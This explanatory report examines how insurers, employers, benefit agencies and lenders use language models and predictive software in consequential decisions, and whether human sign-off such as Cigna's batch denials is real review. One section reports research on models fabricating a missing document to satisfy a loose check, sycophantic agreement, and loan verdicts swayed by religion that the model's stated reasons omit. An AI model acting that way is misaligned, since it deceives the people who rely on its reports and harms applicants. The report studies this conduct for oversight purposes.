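# Language model outputs that become insurance, hiring, benefit and credit decisions without human review

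## What counts as a decision made by a language model

A consequential decision is one that grants, refuses or prices insurance, work, public money or credit for a particular person or organisation. Examples include an insurer refusing to pay for a hospital stay, an employer rejecting a job application, a public agency stopping a benefit and a lender charging a higher rate on a loan. For decades, organisations have made such decisions with the help of software, mostly programs that apply fixed rules or compute a score. They now also use large language models (language models for short), which are trained on text and can read and write it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

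The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about jobs, lending, insurance claims, public benefits, housing, education or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. An output can meet this test even if a person makes the final decision. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

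The Colorado act exempts tools that only summarise or organise a file for a human reader, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This exemption is awkward to apply to language models. People often use them to summarise, and a summary that omits a crucial page can determine the outcome of a claim without recommending anything. Under a more practical test, the model made the decision if a different output would have changed the result and no person weighed the case independently, even if a person signed the decision letter.

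### Language models and predictive models

A predictive model is an older kind of software that computes a number, such as days of care or risk of default, from structured data. It does not generate text. Its developer collects past cases, chooses an outcome to predict and fits a formula to the cases, giving a weight to each factor, such as age, diagnosis code or missed payments. The formula then produces a number for each new case, and somebody has to set the threshold at which that number leads to a refusal. Rules engines are simpler still. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health policy organisation, notes that insurers have long used decision trees to approve treatment.

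A language model reads documents directly, such as a doctor's letter, a CV or a caseworker's notes. It is instructed by a prompt, which is a request in ordinary words. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as a candidate screening agent, which read a résumé and a job description and decided whether to offer an interview. The same models also acted as a loan officer and approved or rejected applications. The researchers did not fit a formula to either task. The model's output is also text, and it can include a verdict, the reasons for it and, on request, the letter to the applicant.

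A manager can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon without a statistician looking at it, and a change of wording in the prompt or the file may change the verdict. The same file can also produce different answers on different runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. With a simple predictive formula, an analyst can calculate how much each field contributed to the score, but a language model's explanation is more text from the same model and may not match what produced the verdict.

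In practice, organisations use the two kinds of software together. A language model can extract fields from a letter for a predictive model to score, or write a refusal based on a score. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a recruitment study by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes "fit scores" that software assigns after analysing applications and skills tests, using weights the recruiter sets for traits such as adaptability. That description could fit either kind. A language model may also have written part of the file being assessed. KFF reports that clinicians use generative AI to write summaries of patient visits, which then enter the medical record automatically, so an insurer's language model may be relying on another language model's account of the patient.

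### Three grades of oversight

In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks an insurer for prior authorization, the confirmation of coverage required before treatment. The request is for fourteen days in a nursing facility for a 78-year-old woman with a broken hip. Her file is forty pages long. The surgeon's summary near the front records that she walks fifty metres with a frame. On page 31, a physiotherapist notes that she lives alone on the second floor and cannot yet climb stairs. A language model with the insurer's criteria in its prompt returns a recommendation to deny the request, with the stated reason that she walks with a frame and can recover at home.

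Without human review, the model's output goes straight to the program that prints letters. The family receives a refusal by evening without anyone at the insurer opening the file.

Nominal review is human sign-off given without the time, information or authority needed to change the result. For example, a nurse might see a model's recommendation to refuse coverage and a three-line summary of the case. She has two hundred more cases that day and a supervisor who questions every override, so she clicks "agree" and the refusal goes out under her name.

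Under substantive review, a physician reads the hospital's records before looking at the recommendation, finds page 31, compares it with the criteria and has the power to approve the stay. He approves ten days, but the review would have been just as substantive if he had upheld the refusal, because the grade depends on what the reviewer examined and was free to do. A low rate of overrides therefore does not by itself prove that review is nominal.

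Regulators use similar tests for whether human review counts. For "meaningful human review", the Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer who has authority to change the decision, is trained, considers the primary evidence, does not default to the output, and has enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The California Privacy Protection Agency, in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, calls for a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies. If not, UK law treats the decision as solely automated, even if someone nominally reviewed it.

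Candidates in the same hiring round can receive different amounts of human review. In an ICO case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them. The successful candidate gets a human decision, but the red candidates do not, even though the same manager enters both results.

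Substantive review can also weaken over time. Language models may worsen automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes part of the problem to fluent explanations, which make advice seem more credible. A reviewer may be less likely to question a well-written explanation than a bare score. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in language model applications, reports repeated warnings in the literature that case-by-case review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is to require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation.

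### Specification gaming, sycophancy and hidden reasoning

Specification gaming means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it was meant to measure. For example, if an operator counts completed files, a claims model might invent the contents of a missing medical record so that the file can close. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a similar case in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave models a batch of tasks in which one task file was empty, and told them that a loose automatic check would look for an answer to every task in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article was missing and wrote a summary of it anyway. Most of the models in the study date from 2025, so its rates may not hold for current ones, but the same thing could easily happen in an office that measures throughput. A dashboard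 there would count the claims file as completed, and someone would have to open the file to see that the medical record was missing.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. A recruiter who says she is leaning against a candidate and then asks whether his experience is thin may get a yes that a neutral question would not have produced. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on twenty everyday choices, from cat names to job offers, in which either option was defensible. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Because either option was defensible, the result measures how far a stated preference moves a model, not how often the model would misjudge a claim.

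Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues class sycophancy as a form of specification gaming. This section treats them separately because specification gaming follows from what an organisation measures, while sycophancy follows from how someone phrased the question. A person in a conversation can notice a slant in their question and ask again. If an automated system applies one prompt to every file, a slant in that prompt reaches every applicant.

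Hidden reasoning refers to factors that affect a model's answer but are missing from its stated reasons. A model might reject a claim because the doctor's letter is in clumsy English but give "insufficient documentation" as the reason. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, two loan files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. Its explanations treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one file and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and neither mentioned religion. Across 2,500 files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, but it is more important for oversight that each explanation, read alone, looked like ordinary credit analysis.

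Careful reading therefore helps less with a model's stated reasons than with an invented record. A reviewer who returns to the primary evidence may reach a better decision, but one who checks only whether the reasons sound sensible will find that they do. If nobody reviews the decision, the stated reasons are the only account of it. In lending, they also have legal weight, because US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons in an adverse action notice. A notice that repeats a model's stated reasons could be specific and plausible but still wrong.

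The comparison of the two loan files is a paired-application test, which submits applications identical except for one feature and compares the outcomes. It can reveal a factor that does not appear in any single explanation. A related legal concept, disparate impact, refers to unequal results for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group, whatever the intent. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used health care costs to estimate health needs. Black patients often have less access to care, so less is spent on their care, and the algorithms greatly underestimated their needs.

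### What lawsuits and experiments can prove

The cost study and the best-known lawsuits concern predictive software. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes nH Predict, the tool at issue in a prominent case against UnitedHealth, as predictive AI. Cigna, which faces a suit over its claims program PxDx, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) that the program does not use AI. The litigation over US humanities grants is an exception, since it did involve ChatGPT. The cases about predictive software can still be good evidence of how institutions behave, including how much time reviewers get, what letters leave out and what a company does with an output. An insurer that lets staff accept a score without checking it may well let them accept a language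 model's text the same way. But these cases cannot show whether a leading question changes a language model's answer, or whether the model's explanation omits what influenced that answer, because the software in dispute does neither.

How far a case has progressed matters as much as what it is about.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | What the plaintiff alleges | Whether the allegations are true |
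| Ruling that a case may proceed | That the law could offer a remedy if the allegations are true | Whether they are true |
| Settlement | That the parties agreed to end the dispute | Who was right |
| Regulator's finding | What officials concluded from the evidence they gathered | Whether it would survive a challenge in court |
| Judgment on the evidence | What happened in that case and whether it broke the law | What other organisations do |
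| Controlled experiment | That a change in the input moves a particular model's output | Whether any organisation uses the model that way |

The strongest proof of what an organisation did is a judgment on contested evidence, followed by a regulator's finding. Complaints, settlements and rulings that let a case continue leave the facts undecided. For example, KFF describes a US Labor Department case alleging that a claims administrator had denied claims in bulk through an automated process, without assessing each one. The case ended in a fund for the patients, without a finding about the process. The parties may also dispute whether the software was used on a particular claim. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit over Cigna's PxDx program proceed, Bloomberg Government reported, but ruled that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts because they could not disprove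 Cigna's assertion that it had not used the program on their claims.

A controlled experiment is better evidence of how a language model behaves than any of these court documents, because the researcher can change one sentence in a file and keep the rest the same. Its weakness is that its conditions can differ from those of real lending. The loan files in Arcuschin and colleagues were synthetic, no lender had written the prompt, and newer models have since replaced several of the seven they tested. Such an experiment can identify an effect that a lender using the model could check for, but finding out whether a real applicant lost a loan because of it would require the lender's own prompts, files and decisions.

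## Where insurers, employers, agencies and lenders use model outputs

A model's output becomes a decision only through a further rule or practice, such as a cut-off score, a setting that pays every claim below a certain amount, or a recruiter's habit of stopping after fifty applications. Organisations publish far more about the models they have adopted than about these rules and practices, so the available figures are a better guide to how common the software is than to how many people it turns away.

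### Health insurance

The best figures on health insurers come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the US states. On 31 October 2024, sixteen states sent a questionnaire to the larger insurers in their markets, with answers due by 22 January 2025. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 78 (84%) of the 93 companies that replied were using AI or machine learning. Including companies that planned to use it or were exploring it raises the total to 86 (92%), according to the regulators' memo on the results, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025).

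Neither figure measures the use of language models alone, because the regulators' definition also included generalised linear models, a statistical technique insurers used long before ChatGPT, along with chatbots and text-recognition software. An insurer with a single regression model would count as a user, as would one that uses a language model to process every hospital letter.

The regulators also asked separately about approving and denying prior authorization requests, and the answers were lopsided in every market.

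| Type of policy | Insurers selling it | Using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval | Using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

Many of these companies were still experimenting. In the individual market, 29 insurers had a model in production for approvals and four had one for denials. "Review for denial" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the software issues the refusal or only flags the request for a clinician to refuse.

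Suppose the hospital in the broken-hip case sends its request to an insurer with an approval model. The insurer usually has no direct access to the patient's medical record. It relies on a summary, often written by staff without clinical training, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), an account of work by the health law scholar Michelle Mello and three colleagues. The software extracts the diagnosis, the treatment and the patient's details and compares them with the insurer's criteria. If the request clearly meets the criteria, the software approves it at once. Otherwise the request goes into a queue for a nurse or physician. One insurer told the regulators that it had built its model to approve requests or pass them to a person, not to deny them.

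Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage to older Americans, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023. There is a good argument for letting software approve the obvious requests and leaving denials to people, because patients wait less and reviewers have more time for hard cases. But human reviewers can still deny requests wrongly. Mello and her colleagues cite an 82% reversal rate on appeal in the same plans, from studies that predate the spread of AI, although patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

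A model that only approves requests can also influence the refusals made by people. The nurse knows that the software did not approve any of the requests in her queue, which may incline her to refuse them. The software may also have lacked the most important facts. According to Stanford Health Policy, tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about support at home.

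Some insurers told the regulators about tools used earlier in the process. One insurer's tool extracts information from scanned clinical documents and shows it to a clinician, who must review and edit the output. Another insurer was exploring models that summarise clinical notes. Language models are well suited to both tasks. The companies describe this work as clerical help, but an omission from the extracted information or the summary can still determine the outcome of a case.

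How much of this use runs without human involvement is harder to establish. The NAIC asked insurers what percentage of their algorithms, excluding generalised linear models, operated with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero, 21 answered 5% and two answered 75%. Because these are shares of algorithms rather than decisions, they could greatly understate how many decisions are automated. An insurer that let just one of its twenty algorithms approve routine requests without human intervention would correctly answer 5%, even if that algorithm settled most of its cases. One respondent asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The answers are also self-reported, although the states had agreed not to use them to judge legal compliance, which removed one reason for companies to distort them.

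After treatment, insurers review claims for payment. In the individual market, 29 insurers were using, planning or exploring automatic decisions on claims that did not look fraudulent. Twenty were doing the same for benefit eligibility, and ten of those had a system in production. Several insurers described software that recommends approval, resolves errors in the claim, or sends expensive or doubtful claims to a human examiner. Cigna's PxDx program also works at this stage. Refusing a claim leaves the patient or the hospital with a bill, whereas refusing prior authorization may mean the treatment never happens.

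PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes insurers shifting their use of AI from processing claims after care towards flagging patients, pre-approving treatments and recommending care. According to KFF, many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical questions. The pledge does not cover denials on administrative grounds, such as when a policy excludes the service. Outsiders cannot check whether these changes have made coverage decisions better or worse because, as Mello complains, insurers have not released the data.

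### Property and motor insurance

The surveys of other insurers are older. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the NAIC's four surveys and dates the motor survey to 2021 and the homeowners' survey to 2023. Of 193 motor insurers, 169 (88%) were using, planning or exploring AI, 155 of them for claims. Of 194 home insurers, 136 (70%) were doing so, 117 of them for claims. The motor survey predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its results describe predictive models and image recognition and don't show how many motor insurers now use language models.

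Motor insurers, like health insurers, started with approvals. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Survey* reports that nine motor insurers were using AI to approve claims and none to deny them. The most common use in motor claims was to give information to adjusters, the employees who assess a loss and decide what to pay. Nearly half of the motor insurers already did this.

A typical motor claim begins with photographs of the car and a description of the accident. One model may estimate the damage from the photographs while another scores the claim for signs of fraud. The insurer can pay a low-risk claim quickly and send a high-risk one to an investigator, so a high fraud score may delay an honest policyholder's payment by weeks, even if the claim is never refused. Insurers also use models to help decide how much to offer. An offer of $3,000 for $5,000 of damage is in effect a refusal of $2,000, but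 it would count as an approval in the statistics. The adjuster can correct the offer, and a policyholder who knows enough can dispute it.

Automated refusals are easier to find when people apply for cover. Cole and colleagues report that motor and life insurers were using AI, or planning to use it, to automate both approvals and denials of applications. In the life insurance survey, from 2023, 58% of the 161 companies were using AI, planning to use it or exploring its use. An applicant rejected by the software has no policy, and so no claim to appeal, and may apply to another company instead.

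Language models appear to have since entered this work. The NAIC's testimony to New York legislators, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance Policies* (2025), lists document summarisation among the uses in both underwriting and claims. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026), by two lawyers, names State Farm, Allstate, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA as carriers that have begun using AI in daily underwriting and claims work. It does not specify which of their tools are language models or what an adjuster must do before accepting an output. Regulators may soon be able to ask insurers directly. Hilton's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they were close to starting a multistate pilot of a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems.

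### Screening job applicants

No regulator has sent employers a comparable questionnaire. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell services to job seekers or recruiters, and the figures vary widely with the wording of the question.

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 65% of US employers let AI reject applicants before a person sees them, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 human resources employees. Roughly a quarter of respondents said that AI rejected up to 25% of applicants, roughly another quarter said 26% to 50%, and 14% said more than half. Of those surveyed, 47% thought that AI might have rejected people they would have advanced. MyPerfectResume sells a résumé builder. Its report does not define AI, so respondents could have been thinking of a language model that reads CVs or an online form that automatically rejects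 anyone without a driving licence.

A survey by Resume Templates, also a vendor, seems to give only weak support to its widely repeated claim that three in four companies allow AI to reject candidates without human oversight. HRD's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests*, which appears to cover the same survey, reports that 35% of respondents said their companies reject candidates on AI recommendations at any stage and 39% said they do so only at the early stages, for a total of 74%. But a recruiter could still read an application before rejecting it on a recommendation. The percentages also apply only to companies that use AI in hiring, which were 57% of the total, so the share of all companies is about 42%.

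Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports lower numbers for employers in the company's annual benchmark research. In North America, 39% of them used AI to screen, match or rank applications, compared with 27% in Asia and the Pacific and 19% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In earlier years, most participants told Survale that they did not use AI to screen at all. The share who said they did jumped when Survale asked in more detail about their tools, so some employers evidently do not think of ranking as screening.

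Applicants' impressions are no more reliable, because a rejected applicant can't tell from an email whether a person reviewed the application. IT Brief UK describes a British study of 424 recruiters and employers and 1,067 candidates, in which 83% of recruiters used AI to speed up hiring and 53% of job seekers believed that AI had rejected them without human review. Together, the surveys make it likely that a large minority of US employers, and possibly a majority, let software reject some applicants without human review, but none of the surveys separates language models from older screening tools.

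Hiring software usually reads the CV, the answers on the application form and perhaps a test result, and compares them with the job description. It returns a score, a ranking or a colour, such as the red, amber and green labels that the UK's data protection regulator described. Some employers set a minimum score, below which the system sends a rejection. Others set none, but the effect can be much the same. If 600 people apply and the recruiter has time to read only the top 50 applications, and she fills the post from those, the other 550 are rejected on their ranking alone. The cutoff then depends on her workload, not on a threshold that anyone chose.

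A recruiter could prevent a bad rejection by reading a sample of applications from the bottom of the list, if her software lets her see them. The employer can change the criteria but may know little about how a vendor's product weighs them. Applicants have sued two such vendors, Workday and Eightfold.

### Interviews run by AI

Some employers now let AI conduct job interviews. In the survey that HR Dive reported, 34% of companies using AI in hiring used it for interviews, and half of those let it conduct them directly. If 57% of companies use AI in hiring, about one company in ten lets AI conduct interviews. According to HRD, 71% of companies using AI in interviews said a human always kept oversight, while 6% said AI ran the process independently.

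The best evidence on such interviews is a field experiment that Jabarian and Henkel report in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 postings (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two.

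Human recruiters made the final choice in all three groups, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants whom the voice agent interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Job starts rose by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. These are relative increases, so a 12% rise would take an offer rate of 10% to 11.2%. According to Chicago Booth, most of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do the same as people or worse.

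A person made the decision in every group, so the experiment tested how well the voice agent interviewed applicants, not how well it judged them. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe such agents as "information-collection technologies". The agent probably drew out information that helped recruiters recognise suitable people. An employer that let the same agent reject applicants could not cite these results in its defence. The results also may not apply to senior posts, where interview topics are less predictable.

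eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as interviews conducted by people, and that technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of the AI interviews. A firm that buys a voice agent to save money will be tempted to shorten that review, perhaps by having a language model summarise or score the conversation. The recruiter's role would then be much more like the nurse's in the insurance example.

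### Public benefits

Benefit rules contain defaults that can end a payment even when no model has recommended it. A claimant who misses a deadline for a form or a payslip may lose the benefit even if still entitled to it. In 2023, US states began reviewing who was enrolled in Medicaid, the public health coverage for people on low incomes. Most of those who lost coverage lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. Software used only to sort post can trigger the same default by misreading a payslip or filing a letter under the wrong name.

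Figures on adoption are sparse and rarely report benefits separately. In a survey by the UK's National Audit Office in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 government bodies said they had deployed AI. That figure covers all types of government work and all types of model.

In US disability benefits, the older tools mostly help to find evidence or likely approvals. The Social Security Administration has long used a predictive model to identify applications that are very likely to succeed, so that examiners can handle them first. It has also developed software called IMAGEN that searches medical records for relevant passages. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a tool introduced in 2021 for high blood pressure claims gathers readings and other evidence from a veteran's health records for a claims processor. In each case the agency leaves the decision to its staff. An applicant whom the predictive model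 does not select keeps an ordinary place in the queue, which is much milder than a refusal. A search tool that misses a relevant passage could do more harm, because an examiner may assume that the evidence is not in the file.

Generative models have come closer to making decisions in unemployment benefits, where Nevada commissioned a tool to draft appeal rulings for a human referee to check. For food assistance, federal law requires that state employees hired under merit rules certify households. A state could therefore use a language model to prepare a case, but an employee would still have to decide it.

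Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used software to read claimants' letters and emails and identify people who may be vulnerable and need a quick reply. The Guardian reported on this system, known as "white mail", in January 2025. The software sets each letter's place in the queue, and a member of staff deals with the letter. The software does not refuse anyone's benefit, but when someone writes that they have no money for food, how soon they get a reply may depend on whether it flags an awkwardly phrased letter as urgent. The published accounts do not establish whether the system uses a language model like ChatGPT's or an older text classifier.

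Under Medicaid managed care, states pay private organisations to run public health coverage. Federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service. KFF notes that the rules do not mention AI, though states can use their contracts to make plans disclose their use of it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) is about WISeR, a pilot in which the federal government is testing AI in Medicare prior authorization.

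None of these programs has a documented case of a language model ending someone's benefit on its own. The litigation over US humanities grants comes closer because it involves public money and officials who used ChatGPT, but the grants went to scholars and institutions and were not benefits that people lived on.

### Credit

Lenders automated their decisions long before language models existed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in 1995. Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, takes in the application and the borrower's credit report and returns a recommendation such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution". Lenders that offer manual underwriting can still have an underwriter assess a "Refer with Caution" loan by hand, but lenders that don't will turn the applicant away.

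People are even less involved in decisions on credit cards and small personal loans. A predictive model estimates the applicant's risk of default, and the applicant may have an answer within seconds. The lender's staff set the cut-off and monitor losses, but they do not normally review each refusal, so refusals are fully automated on a large scale.

Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, has reported that about 90% of the loans on its platform are fully automated. Its filings with the US securities regulator define this as the share of completed loans that needed no human involvement from Upstart between the first rate request and the funding. Because the figure covers only loans that people received, it is good evidence of automated approval but does not show how Upstart's partners refuse applicants. The models behind it are also predictive models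 rather than language models.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024, including insurers, investment firms and lenders, and found that three-quarters were already using AI. Foundation models, the class of large general-purpose models that includes language models, accounted for 17% of the reported uses. Only 2% of all uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the wider adoption of AI agents, which are models that carry out several steps of a task with some independence, but it suggests that firms were slower to let AI make decisions on its own than to start using it.

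Lenders have mostly used language models to process documents. The models can read payslips, bank statements and tax returns, and pass the figures to a predictive model. Suppose an applicant earns $4,200 a month and has monthly debt payments of $1,000, or 24% of her income. If the language model misreads her income as $2,400, the ratio becomes 42%. A lender with a limit of 40% would then refuse her, and the ratio in its letter would match the one in its system. The language model would not have recommended anything, and an audit of the predictive model would find it working as designed. Someone would have to compare the payslip with the extracted figure to catch the error.

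A language model can also draft the refusal letter from the reasons a scoring system supplies. This is safer than asking the model to explain a decision made elsewhere, provided the model only rewords the reasons and does not add or soften any. The lender can check this by comparing the letter with the scoring system's codes.

AI agents have begun to deal with borrowers directly. In 2024 Better, a US online mortgage lender, introduced Betsy, a voice assistant that answers borrowers' questions and collects information for their applications. Under US lending rules, if an application is incomplete, the lender can send a notice listing what is missing and setting a deadline. If the applicant does not reply in time, the lender has no further duty to decide the application. An agent that wrongly judged a file incomplete, or asked for the wrong document, could therefore end an application without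 anyone having refused it.

There is no publicly known case of a language model refusing credit on its own. Models will give a verdict if asked, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the experiment with synthetic loan files described earlier, but lenders have had good reasons to hold back. They already have scoring models that are cheap to run and can be tested against years of repayment records, and they must be able to give specific reasons for a refusal. Still, the absence of a known case is weak evidence that it has never happened. Borrowers can't tell from a refusal letter what software the lender used, and a lender that asked a language model for a verdict would have little reason to advertise it.

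The evidence is strongest where a regulator has asked companies about their software, and where researchers had access to the hiring process itself.

| Sector | Typical output | Kind of model | Documented human role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Approval, referral to a reviewer, extracted facts or a summary | Mostly unspecified; predictive models and text-reading tools | Clinicians decide most denials, by insurers' own account | Good on adoption; poor on outcomes |
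| Property and motor insurance | Damage estimate, fraud score, suggested settlement | Predictive models and image recognition; some document summaries | Adjusters usually decide claims; some insurers automate refusals of cover | Fair, but the main surveys date from 2021 and 2023 |
| Hiring: screening | Score, ranking or rejection | Mixed, and surveys do not separate them | Ranges from a full reading to none | Weak: mostly vendors' surveys with vague questions |
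| Hiring: interviews | Recorded conversation and notes | Conversational voice agents | Recruiters made every final choice in the main experiment | Strong for one firm and one kind of job; weak elsewhere |
| Public benefits | Evidence found in a file, place in a queue, draft ruling | Predictive models, text-reading tools and some language models | Staff decide, by agencies' own account | Fair on individual tools; weak on how often staff depart from them |
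| Credit | Risk score, approval or refusal; extracted figures and draft letters | Predictive models for the verdict; language models for documents and conversation | Often none for small loans; underwriters for some mortgages | Strong for predictive models; no public case of a language model refusing alone |

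## How much a human signature checks

Organisations that use software to prepare refusals often point out that a person signs them. How much that person can check depends on the time available for each file, what the screen shows, how much extra work disagreeing with the software takes, and whether a manager counts how many files they finish. The nurse in the broken-hip case is less likely to reach the physiotherapist's note on page 31 if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and a call to the hospital, even if nobody has told her to refuse anything.

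### Cigna's batch denials

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for persistent bone pain, and it confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims, signed the denial letter. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, cited internal records showing that the same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

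Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for particular conditions. If the procedure matched the diagnosis, the software could approve payment automatically. If it didn't, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials electronically in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

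As ProPublica describes it, PxDx looks up pairs of codes in a list, and is neither a language model nor a predictive model. Because it doesn't read doctors' letters, it can't misread one as a language model might. But it also can't take account of a doctor's unusual reason for ordering a test, which may be explained only in the file.

According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours among all the doctors. At that average, one doctor with 60,000 claims in a month would spend 20 hours on them, and each extra second per claim would add about 17 hours.

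| Average time per claim | Time needed for 60,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 20 hours |
| 10 seconds | About 167 hours |
| 1 minute | 1,000 hours |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 hours |

A full-time employee works roughly 160 hours a month, so five-minute reviews would have required about 31 doctors. Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but based on the number of denials alone, a doctor who worked only on these claims all month would have had less than ten seconds for each. The number of denials comes from an internal spreadsheet that former Cigna doctors said recorded them. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about it.

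Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. A doctor who took the time to open files would have had a visibly lower total, even though the scorecard was not itself a quota.

The savings depended on quick review. Previously, a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test made more sense. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated this would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Under the old process, reviewing those claims could easily have cost more than the denials saved.

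Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and for the other 285,000 the batch signature would be the only human check. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

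Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and no patient loses care because of it, since the review comes after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the program, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed with it. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said directors would reverse a denial if an appeal supplied evidence of medical need. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

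Cigna's best argument is that some coverage rules leave nothing to judge. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, and the diagnosis code is right, an hour with the file wouldn't change a doctor's decision. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's output. If the code is incomplete or the patient is unusual, the doctor needs the medical record, and Cigna's own list of what its directors reviewed does not include one. Five minutes with the same few fields would have helped them very little.

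### Whether pushing a button is deciding

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because a medical director approved every denial.

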